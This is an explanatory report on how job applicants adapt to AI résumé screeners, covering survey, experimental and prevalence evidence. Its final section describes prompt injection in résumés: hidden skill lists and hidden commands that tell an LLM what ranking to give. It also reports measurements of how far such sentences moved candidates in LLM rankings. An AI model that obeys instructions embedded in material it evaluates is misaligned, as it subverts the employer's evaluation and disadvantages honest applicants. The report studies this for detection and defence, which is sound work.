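# Telling manipulation from ordinary strategic adaptation to AI screening systems

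## How do AI systems screen job applicants, and what can an applicant change?

Employers who receive more applications than their staff can read often use software for the first sort. This software, called a *screener*, scores, ranks or filters applicants before a human reads their applications, or without any human reading them. Older screeners search for specific keywords or apply fixed rules. Many newer ones use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can both write and assess applications.

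*Strategic adaptation* is any change an applicant makes because of what they believe the screener rewards. The term is neutral and covers taking evening classes as well as lying. Applicants can adapt to a screener that doesn't exist, as long as they believe it does. *Jobseekers writing their CVs for robots rather than humans, study suggests* (Jones, 2026) reported research by the British jobs site CV-Library, which found that jobseekers were changing their CVs because they thought AI might be reading them. CV-Library worried that the race to "beat" AI could make it harder for candidates to stand out. A few months earlier, FM Business Daily's *The AI Gatekeeper* (2026) had used the same company's research to advise applicants to choose clean fonts and to write bullet points that mirror the job description so that the algorithm detects the key terms.

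### One application, step by step

A hypothetical applicant plans rotas at a hospital, working out which nurses and porters cover which shifts, and wants a job at a logistics company. The posting asks for "workforce scheduling", demand forecasting and SQL, a language for querying databases. The applicant has done workforce scheduling for six years under another name, has never done demand forecasting, and has used SQL twice. They fill in a form and upload a résumé.

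The application form itself may screen people out. *Key findings*, part of a 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes "kill questions" that allow only a yes or no answer. Employers use them to remove people they could not hire, such as those with no legal right to work in the UK, and sometimes people who lack a required skill.

Next, the software extracts the text from the file. It reads the stored characters and has to work out their order, so on a two-column résumé it may run a job title from the left column into a date from the right. It can also pick up *hidden text*, which is content that the software extracts but a human reader does not see.

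The software then sorts the words into fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills, which is called résumé parsing. It saves the resulting profile in the employer's applicant tracking system, the database that tracks each application through the stages of hiring. Parsing mistakes carry over into later steps. For example, if the parser files six years of rota planning under the wrong heading, a later step that searches only the "experience" field will miss them.

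The system next compares the résumé with the job posting. A simple matcher counts shared terms, so it would miss the connection if the posting asks for "workforce scheduling" and the résumé mentions only rotas. An LLM can recognise that the two describe much the same work. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, treat this flexibility as the main attraction of LLM screeners, since candidates with similar qualifications describe them in different ways. They also distinguish recognising that an unusual career meets a requirement, which is part of evaluation, from waiving the requirement, which takes authority that the employer may reserve for a particular administrator.

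The LLM then gives its judgment, which can take several forms. Roy and colleagues tested six:

- a pass or fail
- a grade on an ordered scale
- a numerical score
- a check against each qualification in turn
- a choice between two candidates
- a ranking of a whole list

One study tested four LLMs on 210 résumés and 14 job descriptions. Numerical scores generally tracked differences in qualification better than pass/fail verdicts did. When a model compared two résumés, their order significantly affected which one it picked. An applicant's ranking can therefore depend on a setting that the applicant can't see or change.

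In the design Roy and colleagues describe, the model receives the employer's requirements and screening rules, and the candidate's résumé, as ordinary language. The résumé is evidence and has no authority over the rules. But the model has to distinguish the two, with whatever help the employer's formatting provides, and an applicant can put a sentence in a résumé that is worded as an instruction.

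In the last step, a hiring manager usually opens a dashboard of "fit" scores and picks who goes forward. Employers told the regulator, the ICO, that this step kept a person in charge. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* casts doubt on this, reporting that its staff frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers at all. In one case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated even though a human clicked the button. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

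The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws its evidence from just over 30 employers, all of whom volunteered to talk. That is too few to show how common the pattern is. It may well be worse elsewhere, because employers who volunteer to discuss their hiring with a regulator are probably not the most careless. For the planner, the pattern means that a low score can end the application before anyone has read it.

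Some employers add tests that do not rely on a résumé. The ICO saw behaviour games, psychometric questionnaires, and software that scored interview transcripts or used the language and tone of a recorded interview to predict personality. One company, with about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places, gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements. Applicants can choose how to answer such a test, though they have no document to polish.

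### How widely employers use screeners

The most widely circulated estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring are very high. O'Bannon's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026) takes its headline figure from a Resume Genius survey of hiring managers. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) puts the share at 73%, based on a poll of 1,000 US human resources employees. Both companies sell résumé tools to jobseekers, and the 87% includes employers that use AI in any part of recruitment, even if only to draft the advert. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues repeat a figure of roughly 90% but qualify it with "allegedly". They suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose LLMs without adapting them to hiring, and add that business secrecy makes it hard to get reliable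 statistics on this practice.

Surveys by organisations with less commercial interest in the results give much lower figures. SHRM, the US professional association for human resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in human resources. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, the latter figure was 60%. The recruiting figure still overstates screening, because it includes interview scheduling and job advertising as well as résumé parsing and candidate matching. The data are also unweighted, and the report gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.

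*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a working paper based on the US Census Bureau's business survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% if each firm counts in proportion to its workforce. Human resources is one of the 15 functions the survey covers, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026), so the share of firms that knowingly screen applicants with AI must be smaller. A firm whose hiring platform has an AI ranking feature might not think to report it. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, according to the working paper, though that was only around 10% of those asked.

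German figures look similar. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* ("Growing use of AI in the world of work") found that 18% of the workplaces surveyed in 2025 regularly used AI in human resources, and another 7% were piloting it. *Jedes siebte Unternehmen schreibt Arbeitszeugnisse mit KI* (2026), based on a representative telephone survey of 602 firms by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, describes AI in personnel work as still comparatively rare. The most common use was tailoring staff training, at 16%.

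Survey estimates of how many employers screen applicants with AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go* describes an annual benchmark of employers' hiring practices in which most participants had said informally that they did not screen with AI. When the organisers asked more specifically about screening, matching or ranking applications, 39% of the North American participants said they used AI. Those employers chose to take part, so the 39% is weak evidence about employers in general, but the difference in answers suggests that vague questions can lead surveys to understate AI use as well as overstate it.

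Only a minority of employers therefore probably use AI screening in 2026, and it is much more common among the largest. Large employers also receive a disproportionate share of applications, so the chance that AI screens any one application is likely higher than the share of employers that use it, though none of these surveys measures that chance.

### Eight things the planner could do

Suppose the planner assumes, reasonably for a large logistics company, that a screener will score the résumé. They consider eight changes.

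| Act | Does the planner get better at the job? | What does the screener receive that it did not have before? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a course in demand forecasting | Yes, if they learn from it | A new qualification |
| Replacing "rota planning" with "workforce scheduling" | No | An old skill in the posting's words |
| Simplifying the layout so that the software reads the file correctly | No | Facts that extraction had garbled |
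| Having an LLM rewrite the prose | No | Much the same facts in smoother sentences |
| Describing themselves as more analytical than they think they are | No | A claim the planner doubts |
| Listing SQL, which they barely know | No | A claim that is true only in a thin sense |
| Hiding a list of true skills in the file | No | True facts that the recruiter cannot see |
| Hiding text addressed to the screener | No | An attempt to direct the verdict |

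Three terms describe what an adaptation does. *Improvement* makes the applicant better at the job, as the course does if it teaches the planner to forecast. *Clarification* leaves the applicant unchanged but helps the screener detect a true qualification, and the simpler layout is the clearest example. *Gaming* raises the score without improving the applicant or giving true evidence about them. Hidden text addressed to the screener is gaming whenever it works, because it carries no information about whether the planner can do the job.

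Unlike the other terms, *manipulation* includes a moral judgment. It means adaptation that is wrong because it deceives the employer or bypasses the evaluation. Raising a score without becoming better qualified is gaming, but it isn't manipulation if it deceives nobody and doesn't bypass the evaluation. Mathematical papers often use "manipulation" far more loosely, for any change an applicant spends effort or money to make in response to a rule. In that sense, even taking the course could count.

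Castleman and colleagues divide a candidate's attributes into those relevant to the job and those that should not matter, such as a name or an unrelated hobby. A valid screener must prefer a candidate who has all of another's relevant attributes plus at least one more, and must treat two candidates with identical relevant attributes as equals. To test this, they construct pairs of résumés whose correct order they already know. These tests treat the résumé as a complete and accurate account of the candidate. A real applicant's résumé may not be one, so it helps to define the first three terms using two sets: *R*, the relevant qualifications the planner really has, and *D*, the ones the screener credits them with. Improvement adds to *R*. Clarification leaves *R* unchanged and adds to *D* something already in *R*. Gaming raises the score in some other way, either by adding to *D* something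 that is not in *R* or by influencing a part of the score that does not depend on qualifications.

The acts in the middle of the table are hard to place because the answer depends on facts outside the act. An LLM rewrite, for example, is clarification if the planner writes clumsily and the new version makes six years of scheduling work easier to follow. If the screener just gives higher scores to fluent prose, the score rises without *D* gaining any true information. And if the job involves writing to clients, the rewrite removes evidence of how well the planner writes. Employers don't agree on AI use either. In a survey of recruiters who hire students and graduates, ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment* found that 46% had no problem with candidates using AI at some stages, while another 29% advised against it but did nothing about it. The survey also found that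 45% had given applicants no guidance on when it was appropriate.

Describing oneself as more analytical is also hard to judge because nobody can look up how analytical a person is. The planner's modest opinion of themselves might be mistaken, in which case the bolder description is more accurate. The ICO notes that recruiters set the weights behind fit scores for similar traits, such as being adaptable or resourceful. SQL experience is easier to check, but it is unclear how much experience an applicant claims by listing it. Someone who has used SQL twice has some experience with it, and can write "basic SQL" on a résumé but can't add that qualification to a yes-or-no answer.

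The hidden list of true skills fits the definition of clarification almost exactly, since every item belongs to *R* and the screener now counts it. But the recruiter who opens the file sees a different document from the one the screener scored.

Replacing "rota planning" with "workforce scheduling" could overstate the planner's experience, because at a logistics company the new phrase might include forecasting staff costs, which the planner has never done. If the two phrases do mean the same thing, whether the edit is clarification or gaming depends on the software. A screener that counts terms misses the skill until the planner changes the words, so the edit is clarification. For an LLM that already interprets "rota planning" correctly, the edit adds no information, and if the LLM gives a higher score anyway because the résumé now resembles the posting, the edit is gaming. The planner can't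 know which kind of screener will process the résumé.

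## How do people present themselves when they believe AI is judging them?

One of the planner's eight options was to describe themselves as more analytical than they think they are. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report twelve studies with 13,342 participants, in which people who expected an AI assessor described themselves as more analytical than people who expected a human one. The most likely reason is that they assumed AI rewards analytical people.

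Applicants often have to guess whether software is judging them. In an exploratory survey, Goergen and colleagues questioned 1,421 people who had taken game-based tests from Equalture, a recruitment software company that had not told them who or what was assessing them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), the average guess was 4.69. Applicants who suspected an algorithm more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was weak (0.12).

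### The main experiments

Most results below use *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The ranking tasks use *r* instead, for which 0.1 is small.

| Study | People | Task | Shift towards "analytical" under AI rather than human assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 278 | Rate themselves when applying for a freelance job | *d* = 0.25 |
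| 1 | 513 | Imagine applying to a college | *d* = 0.44 |
| 2 | 1,166 | Imagine applying for a job | *d* = 0.30 |
| 3 | 1,138 | Describe themselves twice, at least four days apart | *d* = 0.26 the first time |
| 4 | 1,789 | Rank their attributes to get into a research pool | *r* = 0.11 |
| 5a | 2,321 | The same ranking | *r* = 0.10 |
| 5b | 2,370 | The same ranking | *r* = 0.06 |
| 6 | 2,370 | The same ranking | *r* = 0.15 |

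Four replications of Study 1, with 1,424 participants between them, gave values of *d* from 0.22 to 0.72.

Only the pilot experiment involved a real job. The researchers advertised for an event planner on Upwork, a freelancing platform, in two postings that differed only in whether an AI or a human would assess the applications. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 for the AI posting and 4.02 for the human one. The researchers could not guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned to the postings, and the result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.042), so the pilot would be weak evidence on its own.

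Participants in Study 1 imagined applying to a fictitious college and were randomly assigned to be told that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. They were not told what the task was. If you picked one person from each group, the one facing the AI would give the more analytical answer about 62% of the time (*d* = 0.44). The groups differed far more in what they thought the assessor valued (*d* = 1.23). In Study 2, which used a representative US sample, the shift toward analytical answers did not vary reliably with how much people knew about AI or how they felt about it. Age was the only personal characteristic tested that clearly mattered, and younger people shifted more.

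Survey answers may not reflect how people would act, so Study 4 attached a consequence. Participants ranked eight attributes by how well each described them, and those who did well could join an exclusive research pool. Four attributes were analytical and four intuitive, and a pretest had found the two sets about equally flattering. The ranks of the four analytical attributes could add up to anything from 10, if they took the top four places, to 26. The median sum was 18, an even balance, when a person would judge the ranking, and 16 when an algorithm would. This difference is equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places. The shift did not depend on how analytical participants thought the position required them to be, which suggests that they were adjusting to the assessor more than to the job.

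### People also adjust for human assessors

Study 3 included a group who described themselves with no mention of an assessment. On a 7-point scale of how analytically they approach tasks, this group averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Expecting a human produced about two-fifths of the shift that expecting an AI did, so an employer who goes back to human screening would see less adjustment, but still some. Goergen and colleagues treat the no-assessment answers as an approximation of the truth, though they are still self-reports.

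To show how the shift could affect hiring, the researchers imagined an employer who accepts anyone scoring above 6 on this scale. Under that rule, 27% of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. Other thresholds produced similar patterns.

The 27% figure shows that selection could be sensitive to the assessor, but it mixes deliberate adjustment with ordinary inconsistency. People give somewhat different answers to the same questions on different days, so some would cross any pass mark without changing their strategy. Participants who faced both assessors rated themselves an average of 0.48 points more analytical under AI (*d* = 0.41), which implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If those changes were roughly normally distributed, about a third of these people described themselves as less analytical for the AI, and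 some of them would pass only under human assessment.

The effect on who gets hired also depends on the employer using a fixed pass mark. If the employer takes the ten highest scorers and everyone's score shifts by the same amount, the same ten people get the job. The ranking changes only if some people adjust more than others. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2026), a later article for managers, argues that the shift makes candidates' self-presentations more uniform. That is plausible, but a higher average doesn't show that candidates have become more alike.

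### The adjustment rests on a guess

If people present themselves differently because of what they assume about AI, changing the assumption should change the behaviour. In Study 5a, some participants facing an algorithm first wrote down reasons their expectations about it might be wrong. They then ranked the analytical attributes about as low as people facing a human did. In Study 5b, the researchers told some participants that it was a mistake to think algorithms ignore emotion and intuition, and asked them for a reason the algorithm might focus on these. This reversed the effect: the median rank sum was 21 in this group, 20 for people facing a human, and 19 for people facing an algorithm without the extra instruction.

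Participants in Study 5b followed the hint even though they learned nothing about how the algorithm would score them, so the study probably replaced one guess with another. There is also some reason for caution about Study 5a, because some participants may have worked out what the researchers were hoping for. In its pretest, writing down counterarguments closed only a little over half of the gap in beliefs about AI and human assessors, yet the gap in behaviour disappeared in the main study.

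In Study 6, some participants learned that AI would sort applicants first and a person would make the final decision. Their median rank sum was 19, halfway between the groups who expected only an algorithm (18) and only a person (20). So the promise of a human decision reduces the adjustment, even though the ICO's evidence suggests that a person may never review low-scoring applicants.

People's guesses about which traits an AI rewards can easily be wrong, since recruiters may want other traits and an LLM can recognise emotional language. In further questions in Study 3, people facing an AI also described themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks, less attentive to ethical and social considerations, and less inclined to put in effort. An applicant for an event-planning job who describes themselves this way may lose points. That would still be strategic adaptation, but not gaming,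 because it wouldn't have raised the score.

### How far these results reach

Apart from the Equalture survey and the Upwork pilot, all the participants came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They are used to following instructions and having their answers checked. The studies focus on a single dimension, from analytical to intuitive, and nobody in them wrote a résumé. The effects in the ranking tasks are small, with a *d* of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. But the direction was the same every time, across different tasks and with preregistered predictions, so the basic effect is probably real. Its size among people who badly need a job is much less certain.

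An earlier experiment appears to point the other way. In *Is anybody listening?* (Langer, König and Hemsing, 2020), 124 participants, mostly German students, recorded spoken answers to interview questions. The half who expected software to evaluate their recordings reported less deceptive self-presentation than those who expected a human rater. They also gave shorter answers and felt they had fewer opportunities to perform. The two findings are compatible because someone can emphasise the trait they think a machine rewards while telling fewer invented stories, particularly when nobody is there to react to them. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people may now expect software to understand much more of what they say.

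These experiments also leave out anyone who would refuse AI screening. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, describes a trial that randomised roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. Requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the share who continued their application by about 53%, and women and the most qualified applicants were especially likely to drop out. If that holds more widely, an employer could lose more good candidates to withdrawal than to exaggerated claims about analytical thinking.

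### Longer work, and possibly worse

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) studied what people produce for an AI assessor. They paid 208 Prolific workers to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of daily life. The captions had to be interesting, effortful and accurate, and each caption ranked in the top 30% for its image earned a $1 bonus. Half of the workers learned that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and the other half learned that a graduate student would.

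| | ChatGPT assessor | Human assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from graduate students (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Workers with an AI assessor wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often. Almog and colleagues use pasting as a sign of outside help, including help from LLMs. Their main finding is that these workers also wrote worse captions. Controlling for length, both ChatGPT and the graduate students graded the captions lower, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. Without that control, ChatGPT still gave the AI-assessed group lower grades, but the graduate students gave it slightly higher ones, mainly because they liked the captions with pasted text.

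Whether to control for length is debatable, because the AI assessor changed how much people wrote, and a longer caption may be better because it has more detail. The raw grades are more relevant to an employer who cares about the finished caption, but the two kinds of grader disagree on them. The controlled result is better evidence of how much care people took, and it shows that they wrote somewhat better for a human when captions of the same length are compared.

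The workers may also have misjudged the human assessors. Almog and colleagues suggest that those writing for a person kept their captions short because they expected a person to prefer concise writing. But an extra 100 characters raised the grades given by graduate students by about one point, and those given by ChatGPT by only half a point. Writing captions for small bonuses is very different from applying for a job, but this is another case of people tailoring what they submit to a preference the assessor didn't have.

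### Impression management before AI

Psychologists studied how candidates adjust to human interviewers well before employers had AI screeners. *Impression management* means trying to influence how other people see you. It can be honest, as when a candidate emphasises a real skill. Deceptive impression management, which many researchers call *faking*, includes embellishing real experience ("slight image creation") and inventing experience ("extensive image creation"). In this report's terms, honest self-promotion is often clarification, but invention never is.

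Almost everyone tries to manage the impression they make in interviews. *Beyond validity*, a review of interview research by Melchers, Ingold and colleagues, describes a field study in which every interviewee promoted themselves. In another study, more than 90% of undergraduates reported some deceptive impression management. In a third, 44% of applicants admitted slight image creation and 21% admitted extensive image creation. Melchers and colleagues conclude that applicants stretch the truth much more often than they lie outright, and that interviewers often tolerate or even expect exaggeration. *Better Together*, however, cites survey evidence that most applicants admit to claiming in-demand skills they lack. The figures vary so much partly because some researchers count any departure from a person's typical behaviour as faking, while others count only conscious distortion.

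Interviewers are also bad at spotting the tactics candidates use. In one study in the review, interviewers' impressions of which tactics candidates had used were not significantly related to what the candidates reported. Human judgment is therefore a poor standard for deciding whether an AI screener is unusually easy to fool.

Evidence is mixed on whether people who manage impressions turn out to be worse workers. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) pooled 18 articles covering 8,635 people. Impression management in interviews correlated at 0.22 with interview ratings, and impression management at work correlated at 0.24 with job performance ratings. The second figure concerns employees who were impressing the supervisors who rated them, so it doesn't show that candidates who impress interviewers go on to do good work.

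Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues, in *Shall we Continue or Stop Disapproving of Self-Presentation?*, put employed people through a simulated selection process and collected performance ratings from their supervisors. They measured faking by comparing participants' answers to a personality questionnaire as applicants with their answers to the same questionnaire for research purposes. People who faked more had better performance ratings, while impression management in the interview was unrelated to the ratings. One explanation is that working out what a situation demands, and supplying it, is a skill that also helps at work. Another is that these people also manage their supervisors' impressions.

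Larger reviews nevertheless find that faking makes personality tests less useful. *Evaluating the impact of faking on the criterion-related validity of personality assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 pairs of samples, one that answered honestly and one that had a reason to look good. In the second group, the tests kept 64% to 72% of their validity, or power to predict outcomes such as job performance. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues) likewise found that the tests predicted better when little depended on the result. These findings can be consistent with Ingold's because even if fakers are decent workers on average, people fake by different amounts, which partly scrambles the test's ranking of them.

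One argument in favour of adjustment is that candidates who correctly work out what an interviewer is looking for may also be better at the job. A candidate who recognises that a question is meant to measure cooperation can talk about cooperation, while one who thinks it is about leadership will give the wrong sort of answer. Melchers and colleagues report that candidates who are better at identifying the criteria get higher interview ratings and also do better in job simulations. They argue that this ability makes interviews *more* valid, because employees also have to work out what an unclear situation requires.

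That defence is weaker for AI screening. To guess well what a human interviewer wants, applicants have to read the question and the person, which is good practice for dealing with colleagues. In Goergen's experiments, people relied on a popular belief about what scores well with machines, and the changes they made didn't correspond to what they thought the job required. Knowing a lot about how résumé parsers work is a real skill, but it isn't relevant to most jobs.

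### What applicants hear, and who hears it

Applicants who don't know what a screener rewards often ask each other. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026) analysed 18,285 entries from 11 Reddit forums about interviews in which applicants record answers for software to evaluate. About 24% concerned strategic self-presentation. The researchers also interviewed 17 people about these systems. Nine described using keywords deliberately, and five described exaggerating their energy or expressions, for example with forced smiles, because they assumed the software was tracking them. One interviewee summed up the plan as "Calm face, solid voice, keywords on cue". People who post on job-hunting forums are not typical applicants, but other applicants find their advice there.

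University career services tend to be more cautious. Dartmouth's graduate school republished *The new arms race*, an article from the jobs site College Recruiter. The article encourages applicants to simplify their layout and use the employer's terms for skills they have, but it warns against inventing qualifications and discourages hidden text. Wake Forest University's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* also advises against hidden text and recommends tailoring the résumé and building a network. Neither page has data of its own, and Wake Forest's relies on an article from the technology site Built In.

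The tips on layout and wording are sound, though borrowing the posting's words may add little when the screener is an LLM. College Recruiter also reassures applicants that humans still make the decision, which is misleading for anyone who scores too low for a manager to open their file. The forums' tip to smile for the camera may be useless or even harmful, and applicants usually can't find out. Several of the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed had received instructions about their internet connection but not about what the system would assess.

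Polishing a résumé with an LLM may help an applicant even if it doesn't make the writing clearer. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), an experiment based on 2,245 human-written résumés, found that LLM screeners can favour text from the same model. Applicants would then do best to use the employer's model, but they ordinarily can't find out which one that is. One autistic Reddit user in Sakib's study reported getting callbacks after using AI to polish their wording and hearing nothing when they didn't. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how an applicant can come to trust a tactic without knowing whether or why it worked.

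There is little direct evidence on who receives good advice. Anyone online can read the Dartmouth and Wake Forest pages, so access is probably not the main barrier. Applicants have to know that good advice exists and be able to tell it from bad advice, and students with a careers adviser can ask for help. *When algorithms evaluate people*, a study of AI video interviews in graduate recruitment, notes that many students meet these systems in their first formal job interviews, with opaque criteria and no feedback. These students have no earlier successes to learn from. Peck and Levashina found that people already in the labour market used impression management only slightly more often than students, but that its correlation with interview ratings was much stronger for them (0.36, compared with 0.15 for students). That research involved human interviewers, so the same gap may not exist with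 AI.

Some applicants find the same tip harder to follow. People with ADHD or autism told Sakib and colleagues that holding eye contact with a camera made it harder to think about the question, and one spent more time preparing how to act than how to answer. If the software ignores eye contact, these applicants give worse answers and gain nothing. Unequal access to good advice could affect how much blame an applicant deserves for gaming. It also makes scores less accurate, because two equally qualified people can get different scores after hearing different rumours. An employer could reduce the guesswork by telling every applicant what its screener assesses. Study 5b suggests that applicants would then adjust to the announced criteria, which would help the employer only if those criteria are hard to satisfy without being good at the job.

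## How common is hidden text in résumés, and can it be found without accusing honest applicants?

Hidden text leaves a trace in the résumé file, so researchers can count it directly. Much of the evidence on how people adapt to AI screening comes instead from their own accounts or from experiments with small stakes. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment platform that took part in the research. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%.

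### What the flagged résumés contained

One collection of résumés came from recent applicants in hireEZ's candidate-matching product, and the other came from many employers' applicant tracking systems, covering six and a half years.

| | Candidate-matching product | Applicant tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
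| Flagged | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Share of flags for hidden qualifications | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Share of flags for hidden commands | 9.5% | 4.3% |

Most hidden qualifications were lists of skills, but some applicants hid work experience, certificates, or requirements copied from the job posting. Hidden commands tell an LLM what verdict to give. Zhang and colleagues call both *prompt injection*, which usually means planting instructions in material an LLM will read. Based on their percentages, about 1,890 résumés contained hidden qualifications and only about 140, or roughly 7 in every 10,000, contained hidden commands. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article about the study, describes the whole 1% as containing hidden instructions, but that description fits only the 140 or so résumés with hidden commands.

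The difference matters because a hidden list of skills may be true. Zhang and colleagues call some of the hidden experience fabricated, but they worked from de-identified files and couldn't check what an applicant had really done. Some of the 1,890 may therefore be like the hospital planner who hides skills they actually have, but nobody knows how many.

Applicants were hiding text well before employers had LLM screeners. In the tracking-system collection, the detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in each half-year from late 2019 to the end of 2023. ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022, so the earlier applicants were presumably aiming at keyword searches. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, back within the earlier range. If the collection is spread evenly over time, each half-year has about 8,700 résumés, so flags fell from about 105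 to 58. That drop is probably too large to be chance, but the movement between 0.6% and 0.8% could easily be noise.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall. Both are guesses.

In the candidate-matching collection, the share of résumés with hidden text fell from around 1.5% to around 1.0% between July 2024 and November 2025, although the paper's abstract says that prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. Kingery reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold over the same months. For the number to rise that much while the share fell, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold.

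### Why other counts differ

*Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, an October 2025 New York Times story published in The Star, gives figures from two companies. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that processes about 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, said it detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI.

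The article doesn't explain how either company counted. The difference may lie in the wording, since "hidden text" could include accidental leftovers from a template, while a "trick" implies intent. The hireEZ data allow a rough test of this explanation. Zhang and colleagues' detector first finds text that a reader would struggle to see, and then an LLM judges whether it looks deliberate. About 2% of résumés reached the LLM and about 1% were flagged, so counting everything from the first step would have roughly doubled the hireEZ figure, far less than a tenfold increase. ManpowerGroup's software may be more sensitive, its applicants may behave differently, or the résumés it scans with AI may be unusual. These figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

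Surveys give much higher numbers. In Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), 41% of 1,200 US jobseekers said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters, while Greenhouse's own estimate from actual résumés that year was 1%. Some gap is expected, because the survey counts people who have ever hidden text and the platforms count files. But if jobseekers all send similar numbers of applications, 41% of them could produce a rate of 1% only by hiding text in about one application in forty. That seems unlikely, because someone who has altered a résumé will probably send the same file to many employers. Some respondents may have thought the question covered ordinary keyword tailoring. Greenhouse also has a commercial interest, since it sells hiring software to employers who worry about such tactics.

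The same survey found that 22% of US hiring managers had caught applicants hiding text. This is much easier to reconcile with hidden text appearing in 1% of résumés. At that rate, a manager who receives 25 résumés has about a 22% chance of receiving at least one with hidden text, though the manager would still have to notice it.

The rate on large platforms is therefore probably around 1% of résumés, with ManpowerGroup as an unexplained exception.

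### Whether added text changes the ranking

Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether hidden text worked. Their data had no hiring outcomes, and they chose not to experiment on live systems because that might have harmed real applicants. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with synthetic résumés in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They gave an LLM ten résumés and a posting for an IT support job, and asked it to rank the candidates from best to worst. They then added one sentence to a résumé and measured how far that résumé moved in the ranking. The sentence was either self-praise, which called the candidate excellent without giving any evidence, or a command to rank the candidate highly.

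In one set of tests, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In another, half had ten years and half had five. The table shows the average number of places gained when only one candidate added the sentence, and the share of trials in which that candidate moved up.

| Who added the sentence | Type | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | Self-praise | 4.2 places (86%) | 0.6 places (7%) |
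| One of ten equal candidates | Command | 4.1 places (85%) | 2.4 places (60%) |
| A more experienced candidate in a mixed group | Self-praise | 1.5 places (59%) | 0.1 places (14%) |
| A more experienced candidate in a mixed group | Command | 2.0 places (79%) | 1.0 place (49%) |
| A less experienced candidate in a mixed group | Self-praise | 3.0 places (41%) | 0.0 places (7%) |
| A less experienced candidate in a mixed group | Command | 6.5 places (93%) | 2.6 places (46%) |

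DeepSeek-V3.2 did almost as badly as it could have among equals. Ten equal candidates have an average rank of 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places, and a candidate who is already first can't move up. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored self-praise but was much more responsive to commands. (Its result for self-praise among equals looks odd. To gain 0.6 places on average while moving up in only 7% of trials, a résumé would have to jump from last or nearly last to first almost every time it succeeded, so one of the two figures may be wrong.)

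Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality limit the effect on average, but that a weaker candidate can occasionally overtake a stronger one. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and commands, this happened more than occasionally. The five less experienced candidates in a group of ten can't have an average rank worse than eighth, so a gain of 6.5 places means they finished at 1.5 or better on average, ahead of nearly everyone with twice their experience.

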